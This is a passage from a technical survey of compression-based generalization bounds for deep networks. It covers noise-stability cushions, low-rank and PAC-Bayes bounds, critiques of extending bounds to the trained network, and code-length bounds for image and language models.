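$$\|J^{i,j}\Delta\phi(x^{i-1})\|\le\varepsilon_i\|J^{i,j}\|_F\|A^i\|_F\|\phi(x^{i-1})\|\le\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\mu_i}\|J^{i,j}\|_F\|x^i\|\le\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\mu_i\mu_{i\to}}\|x^j\|.$$

These inequalities use, in order, the projection guarantee for each row of $J^{i,j}$, the layer cushion and the interlayer cushion. They involve no product of spectral norms because each step compares the error with the actual signal in the network.

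Errors from the lower layers may make the compressed network's input to layer $i$ twice as long as $x^{i-1}$, which may be $c$ times as long as $\phi(x^{i-1})$, so the error bound grows by a factor of $2c$. Choosing $\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\mu_i\mu_{i\to}/(6cd)$ keeps this part of the error below $\varepsilon/(3d)$ of the signal. Units that switch on or off add two more errors of at most $\varepsilon/\rho_\delta$ each. If $\rho_\delta\ge3d$, each of these is also at most $\varepsilon/(3d)$, so each layer adds at most $\varepsilon/d$ and the whole network at most $\varepsilon$.

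Substituting $\varepsilon_i$ into the formula for $k$ and adding up the layers gives Lemma 3. The compressed network has

$$q=\frac{72c^2d^2\log(mdh/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{i=1}^d\frac1{\mu_i^2\mu_{i\to}^2}$$

parameters, and its scores differ from the original ones by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their length on every training input. Setting $\varepsilon=\gamma/(\sqrt2\max_{x\in S}\|f_A(x)\|)$ limits the change in any margin to $\gamma$. The compression theorem then yields Theorem 4.1. If $\rho_\delta\ge3d$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the compressed network $f_{\tilde A}$ satisfies

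$$L_0(f_{\tilde A})\le\hat L_\gamma(f_A)+\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{c^2d^2\max_{x\in S}\|f_A(x)\|^2\sum_i\frac1{\mu_i^2\mu_{i\to}^2}}{\gamma^2m}}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The $q$ numbers also need rounding. Here the proof does fall back on a worst-case product of norms, but only inside a logarithm, where it adds a number of bits roughly proportional to the depth.

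The formula limits how much the method can save. Since $1/\mu_{i\to}^2\ge h^i$ and $1/\mu_i^2$ is at least the stable rank, layer $i$ adds at least its width times its stable rank to the parameter count, even before multiplying by the factors in front of the sum. In a layer 1,000 units wide with a million weights, a cushion $\mu_i$ of 0.3 gives a count of at least about 11,000. A chance-level cushion gives at least a million, so the method saves nothing.

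The condition $\rho_\delta\ge3d$ is demanding, since a 19-layer network needs $\rho_\delta\ge57$. If the noise lines up with a layer's weights in the worst way, no value of $\rho_\delta$ above 1 can be guaranteed. If the noise is evenly spread, the same calculation gives about $\sqrt h\,\mu/c$, which is 23 for a layer with $h=4{,}096$ units, a cushion of $\mu=0.5$ and $c=\sqrt2$. The true value is higher when few units switch on or off. Arora and colleagues describe the measured $1/\rho_\delta$ as a small constant, but the theorem needs it to shrink as depth grows. They note that the condition could be removed by making the stronger assumption that the nonlinear part of the error shrinks faster than the noise.

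The general compression theorem allows the bound to be improved by putting the initial weights in the helper string and leaving out a small fraction of the training inputs. Leaving out these inputs prevents one badly aligned image from determining the cushion for a whole layer.

### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies one small filter at every location of an image. This sharing already saves parameters but makes the compression argument harder. If Algorithm 1 compresses the filter once, the same error recurs at every location, and these errors can add up instead of canceling. Compressing a separate copy of the filter for each of the $n_1n_2$ locations makes the errors independent but multiplies the parameter count by $n_1n_2$, which is 1,024 for a $32\times32$ image.

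Arora and colleagues make the errors $p$-wise independent, meaning that the errors at any $p$ locations are independent of one another. Their Algorithm 4 draws a random $kp$-dimensional subspace of the space of possible filters and stores the filter's projection onto it, which takes $kp$ numbers. Each location then uses its own $k$ random filters from that subspace to produce a different compressed copy of the filter. The helper string holds all the random filters.

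This works because $kp$ independent Gaussian vectors span a uniformly random subspace of dimension $kp$. Drawing the subspace first and then $kp$ vectors inside it gives the same distribution as drawing the vectors freely. The vectors for more than $p$ locations cannot all be independent, because they share this $kp$-dimensional subspace. Setting $p=\log(1/\eta)$, typically a few dozen, is enough for the total error to concentrate nearly as well as with full independence.

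The proof also requires every part of the image to matter about equally. A Jacobian is $\beta$ well-distributed if the part belonging to any single location has Frobenius norm at most $\beta/\sqrt{n_1n_2}$ times that of the whole. Theorem 5.1 then has the same form as Theorem 4.1, with each term of the sum multiplied by $(\beta\lceil\kappa_i/s_i\rceil)^2$, where $\kappa_i$ is the filter's width and $s_i$ is the distance between neighboring positions. For a $3\times3$ filter that moves one pixel at a time, $\lceil\kappa_i/s_i\rceil^2=9$, because each pixel falls under nine positions of the filter. The interlayer cushion is also redefined, which makes it larger by a factor of up to $\sqrt{n_1n_2}$.

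### The 2018 measurements

Arora and colleagues tested the theory on two image classifiers, VGG-19 and AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10 for 299 epochs (passes through the data). Both reached 100% training accuracy. Validation accuracy was 92.45% for VGG-19 and 77.22% for AlexNet. A second AlexNet, trained on randomly shuffled labels, also reached 100% training accuracy but only 9.86% validation accuracy.

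Arora et al. injected Gaussian noise at one layer of VGG-19, with a norm 10% that of the layer's input, and found that the relative error fell rapidly in the higher layers. The layer cushion was much larger in the trained network than in a randomly initialized one, especially from layer 8 upward, where most of the weights are. The other three quantities stayed favorable, so they credited the layer cushion for generalization.

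The two AlexNets support this reading, since the one trained on true labels had larger layer cushions and a smaller activation contraction. The bound also kept falling after epoch 120 of VGG-19's training, when training error was almost zero but test error was still improving. Only the shape of the curve can be compared, because the bound was rescaled to the range of the measured error. Three networks are too few to establish a general correlation.

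Ignoring depth and logarithms in all the bounds, the new one was orders of magnitude below its predecessors on VGG-19. The closest competitor, which multiplies spectral norms, came to about $10^{15}$, far above even a plain count of weights. The paper also lists the new bound's effective parameter counts for seven of the layers:

| Layer | Actual parameters | Effective parameters | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
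| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

Several later layers shrink to between 1% and 3% of their original size, but layers 4 and 6 grow to several times theirs. With about 4.2 million effective parameters across the seven layers and 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the finite-set bound is about 5.4 even at one bit per parameter. Leaving layers 4 and 6 uncompressed lowers the count to about 830,000 and the bound to 2.4, which is still vacuous because it is above 1.

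These counts also leave out depth, logarithms, constants and the ratio of score length to margin. For a fully connected network with 19 layers of 4,096 units, the factor $72d^2\log(mdh/\delta)$ in Lemma 3 is about 690,000 at $\delta=0.01$. The convolutional version has more logarithms and an unspecified constant. The measurements therefore guarantee nothing about VGG-19's error rate, though they do show that noise stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones and explains much of the slack in the older bounds.

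### Low-rank layers

Theorem 4.1 charges each layer at least its width times its stable rank. Ledent and colleagues obtain a similar count without measuring noise. For fully connected networks they bound the gap by roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\sum_i(w_i+w_{i-1})\,\mathrm{rank}(A^i)}{m}},$$

where $w_i$ is the width of layer $i$. Norms enter only through logarithms. With ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, the numerator is 2 million, compared with about 100 million for counting every weight. At 50,000 examples the bound is still about 6.

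Trained matrices usually have many small singular values $\sigma_j$ instead of exact zeros. Ledent and colleagues therefore use the sum $\sum_j\sigma_j^p$, which approaches the rank as $p$ goes to 0. Their proof splits each matrix at a threshold, counting parameters for the part with large singular values and applying a norm-based bound to the rest. Arora and colleagues' rederivation deletes the part with small singular values. The number of examples required grows with the product of spectral norms to the power $2p/(p+2)$. This power is 0 at $p=0$ and 1 at $p=2$, compared with 2 in the 2017 bound. Each layer can have its own $p$, chosen after training. A further version replaces the norms of the lower layers with the measured lengths of their outputs, much as the cushions do.

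Weight decay gives a reason to expect low rank in deep networks. In a network without ReLU, the product of the layers is a single matrix $A$. Among all ways of writing $A$ as a product of $L$ matrices, the smallest sum of squared weights is $L\sum_j\sigma_j^{2/L}$. Weight decay penalizes this sum of squares, so as $L$ grows it comes close to penalizing the rank of $A$. Similar results hold for ReLU networks under specific conditions, but most concern the rank of the layers' outputs rather than of the weights.

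Ledent and colleagues tested their bounds on MNIST with hidden layers 300 to 700 units wide. To encourage low rank, they placed four linear layers before each nonlinear one and used the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90% or more. Their bounds grew more slowly with width than older bounds, while the actual generalization gap stayed about constant. The plotted values omit constants and logarithms, and they say the bounds remain vacuous for large networks.

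Other low-rank bounds also remove some of the worst-case factors. The bound in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2024) still multiplies spectral norms and, as Ledent and colleagues point out, contains an unspecified constant raised to the power of the depth. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) applies bounds of this type to networks with random low-rank weights and finds that the bounds are vacuous. For transformers, *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) gives a bound for layers of limited rank that removes the factor exponential in depth $L$ and reduces the remaining dependence on depth from $L^{3/2}$ to $\sqrt L$.

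Two further papers identify sources of looseness in the spectral-norm bound. The PAC-Bayes proof of that bound adds noise equally to all $h^2$ weights of a layer, although only a few directions of change affect the output of a network with $K$ outputs. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) restricts the noise to those directions and replaces $h^2$ with $K$, which is 10 for CIFAR-10. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), each direction contributes a term of the form $\log(1+x)$, and replacing this term with the larger quantity $x$ gives a spectral-norm bound. For $x=10^6$ the logarithm is about 14, and in some cases the two bounds differ exponentially.

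### Rescaling and pruning

Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by $\lambda>0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ does not change the function a ReLU network computes. A good measure of simplicity should not change either, but the layer cushion does. In the $2\times2$ example above, multiplying the second unit's incoming weights by 10 turns $A$ into 10 times the identity matrix. The smaller of the two cushions rises from 0.0995 to 0.71, and $1/\mu^2$ falls from 101 to 2. The next layer's cushion also changes, so the total count may go up or down. The cushions are guaranteed to stay the same only when a whole layer is rescaled by one factor.

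PAC-Bayes bounds have the same defect. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, illustrate it with a single hidden unit, $f(x)=w_2\max(w_1x,0)$. Multiplying $w_1$ by $\lambda>0$ and dividing $w_2$ by $\lambda$ leaves the function unchanged, but with a Gaussian $P$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ centered at zero, the divergence grows like $\lambda^2w_1^2/\sigma^2$ as $\lambda$ increases. They search for the rescaling that minimizes the divergence. This problem is strictly convex in the logarithms of the rescaling factors, so adjusting one unit at a time reaches the unique optimum.

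They tested this on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million weights and 86% test accuracy. Rescaling typically cut the divergence to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, which brought some previously vacuous bounds below 1. The guarantees are modest, but the computation includes all the constants, unlike the 2018 comparison.

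The measure itself can also be made invariant to rescaling. The product of the weights along a path from input to output does not change under rescaling, because each factor $\lambda$ cancels. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) uses such products to bound how much a change in weights can alter the output. The bound covers many modern architectures, including VGG networks, and applies to pruning (setting weights to zero) and quantization (rounding weights to a few values).

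Arora and colleagues' theorems rely on measured cushions and don't explain why a trained network should be compressible. El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025), in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, prove that wide networks can be pruned or quantized after training, under assumptions about the scale of the weights but none about the data. Their algorithm replaces one weight at a time with a random value whose mean is the original weight, so the first-order effect on the loss averages to zero. At each step, it picks the weight whose replacement has the smallest second-order effect.

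This method can remove a fixed fraction of the weights, and in the paper's experiments the resulting error fell as the networks became wider. It also avoids products of spectral norms by tracking the average loss instead of the loss on the worst input. But the number of remaining weights still grows with the size of the network, so the result does not by itself give a useful generalization bound.

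## Whether the bound covers the network that was trained

Theorem 2.1 bounds the error rate of the compressed classifier $g$, but not that of the trained network $f$. The theorem assumes only that $f$ and $g$ give similar scores on the training set, so their scores could differ by any amount on other inputs.

### A network that matches only on the training set

Suppose $g$ has a short description and classifies every training example correctly. Let $f$ equal $g$ on the $m$ training inputs and give its highest score to a wrong class on every other input. If inputs vary continuously, a new input almost never matches a training input, so $f$ has 0% training error and 100% true error. Yet $f$ is $(0,S)$-compressible via $G$, and Theorem 2.1 gives a small bound that is correct for $g$ but would be false for $f$.

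A ReLU network cannot jump at isolated points, but a wide enough one can approximate this $f$ as closely as desired by matching $g$ only in a tiny ball around each training input. SGD probably would not find such a network, but the theorem's premises allow it, so a bound that covers $f$ needs a further premise that excludes such networks.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge the gap: "The framework proves the generalization not of f but of its compression." They name one exception, the spectral-norm bound they rederive. There, the compressed network $g$ is $f$ with small singular values deleted, and the two networks give nearly the same scores on every input of bounded length. For the noise-stability bound, they suggest proving that a network with good cushions on the training data has them on all inputs, but leave this to future work.

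Whenever $f$ makes a mistake, either $g$ makes one too or the two disagree. Therefore

$$R(f)\le R(g)+\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f\text{ and }g\text{ predict different classes}\big].$$

The last term is about 1 for the constructed $f$. Extending a compression bound to a real network means showing that this term, or a similar measure of the difference between $f$ and $g$, is small.

### Extending the bound by proof

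Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, split the gap of $f$ into two parts:

$$R(f)-\hat R(f)=\big[R(g)-\hat R(g)\big]+\big[(R(f)-R(g))-(\hat R(f)-\hat R(g))\big].$$

The first bracket is the gap of the small classifier. The second concerns the difference between the losses of $f$ and $g$. If $f$ and $g$ have similar outputs on new data, this difference has a small variance, and its training average lies close to its mean. The argument relies on outputs staying within a fixed range and on the loss changing no faster than the output.

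The last step is to show that $f$ and $g$ have similar outputs on new data. Let $\hat r$ be the root-mean-square difference between $f$ and $g$ on the training set, and $r$ the same quantity on new data. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with high probability, $r^2\le2(\hat r^2+r_*^2)$, where $r_*$ depends on how rich the set of possible differences $f-g$ is. In the final bound, $\hat r$ is multiplied by about $1/\sqrt m$, whereas the usual bound for $g$ includes $\hat r$ without this factor.

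The extra premise is that $f$ belongs to a restricted set $F$ chosen before anyone sees the data. If $F$ contained a network like the constructed $f$ for every training set, some differences $f-g$ would vanish on the sample and be large elsewhere, so $r_*$ could not be small. In the paper's main example, the $j$-th singular value of each weight matrix is at most a constant times $j^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha>1/2$. The bound then grows with the number of units, whereas it would grow with the number of weights if $F$ contained all networks. For ten layers of 1,000 units and 50,000 examples, the bound's main factor is about 1.4, compared with 45 for counting weights, if one ignores norms, logarithms and constants. One of those constants is unknown, so nobody can compute the bound.

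Grønlund and colleagues use the randomness of the compression instead. Suppose that at every possible input, random compression changes the scores of $f$ noticeably with probability at most $1/m$. Then, on average, it changes them noticeably on at most a fraction $1/m$ of new inputs, and a bound for the compressed classifier also applies to $f$ after being loosened only slightly. The random projection of a linear classifier meets this condition because its guarantee holds for any fixed input, so the argument gives a bound for the original linear classifier.

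Compression of a deep network is reliable only at inputs with good cushions. Grønlund and colleagues' Theorem 4 therefore requires the compression to be accurate only at inputs where measured parameters, such as the reciprocals of the cushions, stay below limits taken from the training set. Rounding the parameters to integers leaves at most $m^{2d+1}$ combinations for $d$ layers and $m$ training examples. A union bound over these combinations adds only about 0.012 for 19 layers and 50,000 examples. Grønlund and colleagues use the theorem to extend Arora and colleagues' bound to the trained network $f$, up to an unspecified constant.

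As stated, however, Theorem 4 is false, because the constructed $f$ satisfies its premises. Suppose the only parameter is 1 where a classifier agrees with $g$ and 2 where it does not, and that the compression replaces every classifier with $g$ when the limit is 1 and leaves it unchanged when the limit is 2. On the training set the parameter of $f$ is always 1, so the theorem counts only one compressed classifier and gives $f$ an error rate near zero, although its true error rate is 100%. Nothing in the theorem guarantees that parameters that are small on the training set stay small on new data. Cushions are less arbitrary than this parameter, so the bound for deep networks may still be true, but that guarantee has to be proved for them.

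*Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) proves such a step under stronger conditions. On the training data, the outputs of the hidden layers and the Jacobians between layers must have small norms, and the input to every ReLU must be well away from zero. The proof goes layer by layer, starting from the input. If the conditions for the lower layers hold at some input, adding Gaussian noise to the weights barely changes the quantities in the next layer. A PAC-Bayes bound then shows that the next layer's condition, which holds on the training set, also holds for most new inputs. At the output layer, the same argument applies to the margin, and the resulting bound covers $f$ itself, without noise or compression.

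With trained weights $W$ and initial weights $Z$, the bound on the gap is of order

$$d\sqrt{\frac{\|W-Z\|_F^2}{\sigma^2m}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest noise level that the conditions allow. It contains no product of spectral norms, but $1/\sigma$ grows with the reciprocal of the smallest ReLU input in the network over the whole training set. Some units come arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the bound enormous. In tests on MNIST with 40 units per layer, the other terms grew with depth as $1.57^d$, compared with $2.15^d$ for the product of spectral norms. The full bound was still orders of magnitude above older ones at most depths, although it did better at 28 layers.

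### Measuring the disagreement

Bazinet and colleagues estimate the disagreement term by counting how often $f$ and $g$ disagree on inputs that neither used in training. These inputs need no labels. If the classifiers disagree on $k$ of $n$ inputs, the bound on the term is the largest disagreement rate at which $k$ or fewer disagreements would occur with probability at least $\delta$. With no disagreements among 10,000 inputs, the bound is about 0.05% at 99% confidence. For the constructed $f$, it would be close to 100%, because $f$ disagrees with an accurate $g$ on almost every new input.

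The surrogate $g$ need not be a compressed copy of $f$. In one experiment, Bazinet and colleagues trained it separately and bounded its error by its description length. The target $f$ was a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 (an 18-layer image classifier) on CIFAR-10:

| Data | Test error of $g$ | Bound for $g$ | Test error of $f$ | Bound for $f$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.89% | 2.45% | 0.50% | 3.45% |
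| CIFAR-10 | 14.95% | 20.15% | 5.84% | 35.06% |

These bounds are non-vacuous and apply to $f$ without modification. The CIFAR-10 bound is loose partly because $f$ is much more accurate than $g$. Their error rates are 5.84% and 14.95%, so they must disagree on at least 9.1% of inputs, and this method could not give a bound below about 24% even with unlimited data.

Compression also contributes little to the bound. On CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues trained the surrogate on half of the training set and then compressed only a small set of added weights, to about 30 bytes. These weights barely improved the surrogate, if at all. Surrogates trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest gave tighter bounds for $f$, of 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10. Testing $f$ directly on the 9,000 CIFAR-10 images reserved for measuring disagreement, using their labels, would give a bound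 of about 6.4%. The method is useful when unlabeled data are plentiful, but it doesn't explain why $f$ generalizes.

One can compare a network with its compressed copy even when neither has a useful bound. For two language models that classify Amazon reviews, DistilBERT and GPT-2, rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim a bound for $f$ itself, without a surrogate. They divide the input space into 200 cells and add to the training error a term computed from the number of training examples in each cell. They report error bounds of 40% to 56% for 30 ImageNet networks, using randomly placed cells.

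The added term does not depend on the network, so it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks in this experiment. The constructed $f$ makes no training errors, so the theorem would bound its error rate on new inputs at 36.65%, but $f$ is wrong on every new input. The theorem therefore cannot be correct. Its proof conditions on the trained network and then treats the training examples as independent draws from $D$, although training used those examples to choose the network. Bazinet and colleagues computed this bound on smaller data sets and got 87% for MNIST and 91% for CIFAR-10, about the error rate of random guessing.

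### The limits of uniform convergence

A uniform convergence bound limits the gap for every classifier in a set at once. The finite-set bound is one example, as are bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or covering numbers. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) construct a problem in which every two-sided uniform convergence bound, meaning one that limits $|R-\hat R|$, is nearly vacuous for $f$, even if the set contains only classifiers that training produces from typical data.

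Each input in their example has two parts, $x=(x_1,x_2)$. The first part is $x_1=2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector with $\|u\|^2=1/m$. The second part is pure noise, with $N$ independent Gaussian coordinates of variance $32/N$, where $N$ is much larger than $m$. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example to increase $y$ times the score. This gives

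$$w_1=2mu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^m y_i x_{2,i}.$$

On a new input, $w_1$ contributes $4m\|u\|^2=4$ to $y$ times the score, and $w_2$ contributes noise of variance $1024m/N$. For $N=10{,}000m$ the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the classifier is almost never wrong. On a training input, $w_2$ contains that input's own noise, which adds about $\|x_2\|^2\approx32$ and brings the total to about 36. If the sign of $x_2$ is reversed in every training example, the total becomes about $4-32=-28$, and the classifier gets every one wrong.

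Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered data set $S'$ is as likely as the original $S$. A uniform bound that holds for at least three quarters of data sets must therefore hold for both data sets in some such pair. It must then cover the classifier trained on $S$ when the empirical error is measured on $S'$. That error is 100% while the true error is near zero, so the bound must be close to 1.

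This argument might not apply to a strictly one-sided bound, because here the empirical error is too high instead of too low. It does apply to the usual one-sided bounds, since they have two-sided versions of almost the same size. For example, adding $\ln2$ to $\ln|H|$ makes the finite-set bound two-sided. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the standard ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound into one for a single network also fail, including the one used in their own noise-resilience bound.

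A ReLU network trained in the ordinary way behaved similarly. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the network had 100,000 hidden units. Its test error fell as the training set grew to about 65,000 examples. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. The network had small irregularities around the training points. These were milder than those of the constructed $f$, and new inputs rarely fell within them.

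They also found that spectral-norm bounds can rise as data are added. For MNIST networks trained on one example at a time, doubling the training set cut the test error by about 26% but raised the bounds by about 60%. With batches of 32, the bounds fell, but more slowly than the test error. This matters for compression because the spectral-norm bound is the one that Arora and colleagues could apply to $f$ itself.

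Theorem 2.1 still applies to the linear example. Dropping $w_2$ and multiplying $w_1$ by 9 gives a classifier $g$ with few parameters, whose scores closely match those of $f$ on the training set. The bound for $g$ is small and correct, but no two-sided uniform convergence argument can extend it to $f$. In particular, Suzuki and colleagues' bound is vacuous here for any set $F$ that contains the trained classifiers. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) lists the bounds of Arora and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues among those that fail to fully explain generalization. This criticism is about how much the bounds explain about $f$, not whether they hold for compressed networks.

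The example also does not rule out PAC-Bayes bounds for randomized networks, and uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that compression and added noise give good bounds because they suppress the part of the network that corresponds to $w_2$. Bazinet and colleagues' method avoids the problem because it compares one fixed pair of classifiers on new inputs. In the linear example, $f$ and $g$ agree on nearly all new inputs, so 10,000 unlabeled inputs would be enough to give an error bound for $f$ within about 0.05 percentage points of the bound for $g$.

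## Bounds from the length of a network's code in bits

The noise-stability bounds estimate how much a network could be compressed, and they leave some constants unspecified. A more direct method is to compress the network into a file and put the file's size into the weighted bound for a countable set of classifiers. This gives a definite number, but the bound applies to the network decoded from the file, which may differ from the original.

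### How a code becomes a bound

The weights $P(h)=2^{-b(h)}$, where $b(h)$ is the length of $h$'s codeword in bits, are valid for any prefix-free code, meaning one in which no codeword is the beginning of another. To see why, imagine tossing a fair coin forever and writing down the results as bits. The sequence begins with the codeword of $h$ with probability $2^{-b(h)}$. It cannot begin with two different codewords, so these probabilities sum to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). With these weights, the weighted bound becomes

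$$R(h)-\hat R(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{b(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Suppose a network takes up 100 kB, or 800,000 bits, and the training set has 1.28 million examples, as ImageNet does. Then $b\ln2$ is about 554,500, and the right-hand side is about 0.47. Halving that value requires a file a quarter of the size.

Everything the decoder uses must be fixed in advance, including the architecture, the decompression program and any random seeds. Ordinary files become prefix-free if each one is preceded by its length. Zhou and colleagues note that this adds only about 70 bits, even if files can be as large as $2^{64}$ bytes. Choosing the best of 1,000 compression settings after training adds another 10 bits.

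The square-root formula is loose when the code is long. A network with error rate $R$ makes no mistakes on $m$ training examples with probability $(1-R)^m$. Setting this equal to $\delta2^{-b}$ and ignoring the small effect of $\delta$ gives

$$R\le1-2^{-b/m}.$$

For the 100 kB network, this bound is 35% instead of 47%. The bound stays below 100% for code of any length, so a fairer test is whether it is below the error rate of random guessing, which is 99.9% on ImageNet. A bound by the mathematician Olivier Catoni gives a similar improvement for networks that make some training errors.

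### Image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues applied Catoni's bound to networks compressed with standard engineering tools. They began with LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 weights, trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST. They removed all but 1.5% of the weights and rounded the rest to 16 values. The remaining 6,500 or so weights take about 3 KiB at 4 bits each, but the whole file takes 8.1 KiB, mostly because it also records which weights remain.

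They then shortened the effective code by applying a PAC-Bayes bound to the network with Gaussian noise added to its weights. The bound is smaller when the network tolerates noise. This saved 1.88 KiB on MNIST and 102 KiB for MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier with a compressed file of 452 KiB.

The resulting ImageNet bound of 96.5% was the first to beat guessing on that data set, and it depended on Catoni's formula. The simpler formula would have given 123%, the sum of the noisy MobileNet's 35% training error and a square-root term of 88% for a 350 KiB code. Zhou and colleagues estimated that a sharp bound for a network with 70% test accuracy would need a code of about 30 KiB.

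Sanae Lotfi and coauthors shortened the codes much further in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They restrict training to a random subspace, writing the weights as

$$w=w_0+Av,$$

where $w_0$ holds the initial weights and $A$ is a random matrix with far more rows than columns. A seed chosen in advance generates both, so they act as a helper string. Only the short vector $v$ is trained, rounded and stored.

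| Data | Network | Code length | Error bound |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST | LeNet-5, 2018 method | 6.23 KiB | 46% |
| MNIST | LeNet-5, 2022 method | 0.38 kB | 11.55% |
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet, 2018 method without noise | 0.47 MiB | 98.6% |
| ImageNet | MobileNet, 2018 method | 350 KiB | 96.5% |
| ImageNet | MobileViT, 2022 method | 46.3 kB | 94.1% |

The 2022 method also gave the first non-vacuous bounds for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with data-independent weights $P$. On ImageNet, however, an 87% shorter code improved the bound by only 2.4 percentage points. By the square-root formula, a 46.3 kB code adds about 0.32 to the bound, so most of the 94.1% bound must come from the compressed network's training error.

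Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, recomputed the 2022 bounds for training sets of different sizes and found that the compressed network's training error grew with the training set until it was close to its test error. The original networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so they argue that such a bound mainly measures the quality of the compression method. They also object that the code length stayed nearly constant as data were added. This objection seems weaker, because a fixed number of coordinates stored at a fixed precision should take about the same number of bits however much data there is.

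### Language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or a character. Its loss on a token is $-\ln p$ nats, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Guessing uniformly among $V=50{,}000$ tokens gives a loss of $\ln V\approx10.8$ nats, so a bound above that is vacuous.

Lotfi and coauthors first treated whole documents as training examples, because neighboring tokens are not independent. Their 2024 method, SubLoRA, learns low-rank changes to the weight matrices and confines them to a random subspace. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (2025) that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. A non-vacuous bound therefore requires compressing the model by a factor of more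 than 100, which badly damages it.

A second paper by Lotfi's group in 2024 used tokens as the examples. At each position, it compares the loss on the actual next token with the average loss if that token were redrawn given the same preceding text. Given that text, the difference has mean zero, so a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent data applies. If no loss exceeds $\Delta$, the network's code is $b$ bits long and there are $D$ tokens, the average difference is at most about $\Delta\sqrt{b\ln2/(2D)}$. With billions of tokens, this bound stays small even for much longer codes. However, the guarantee is narrower, since it covers redrawn next tokens in the training text but not new documents. The paper gives bounds for versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA2, which Than and Phan note are modified from the originals.

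Finzi and colleagues improved the token bound by taking into account how much the losses vary. Let $C\approx b\ln2/D$ be the code length per training token, in nats. For a model $h$ and its rounded version $q$, the expected loss of $q$, after a slight smoothing of its predictions, is at most

$$\hat R_h+C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+(\hat R_q-\hat R_h).$$

The terms after the training loss $\hat R_h$ have the following meanings:

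- $C\ln V$ is the code length per token multiplied by the loss of a uniform guess. The 2024 bound had $\sqrt{C/2}$ in place of $C$, which is larger whenever $C<1/2$.
- $\Sigma$ measures how far the actual losses are from those the model itself would expect, given its predicted probabilities.
- $\sqrt{2C}$ is the cost of smoothing. A loss of $-\ln p$ has no upper limit, so the proof mixes the predictions with a small share of uniform guessing.
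- $\hat R_q-\hat R_h$ is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights.

A model with $N$ weights, stored at 3 bits each and trained on $D=20N$ tokens, has $C$ of about $1/9$ whatever its size. Models with this ratio of tokens to weights are called compute-optimal, because it is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. If $\Sigma$ and the rounding loss are both around 0.1, the terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. Training loss is typically around 2 nats, so the bound is well below 10.8.

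Finzi and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights trained on the Pile, a text collection. They used checkpoints trained on about 20 tokens per weight and rounded the weights to 4 bits, leaving out the largest model because it did not round properly. A model with a billion weights then has a 500 MB code and 20 billion training tokens. The bounds improved with model size because the training loss, $\Sigma$ and the rounding loss all fell. The two largest terms, $C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$, did not improve, since the code and the training data both grow in proportion to the number of weights.

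### Coding a model through its training data

Prequential coding avoids storing the weights. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of an untrained model. The sender encodes the first batch of training data using the model's predictions, which takes $-\log_2p$ bits for data of probability $p$. The receiver decodes the batch, and both train their copies on it in the same way. They repeat this for each batch. At the end, the receiver has all the data and the trained model. The total code length is the area under the training loss curve, regardless of the number of weights.

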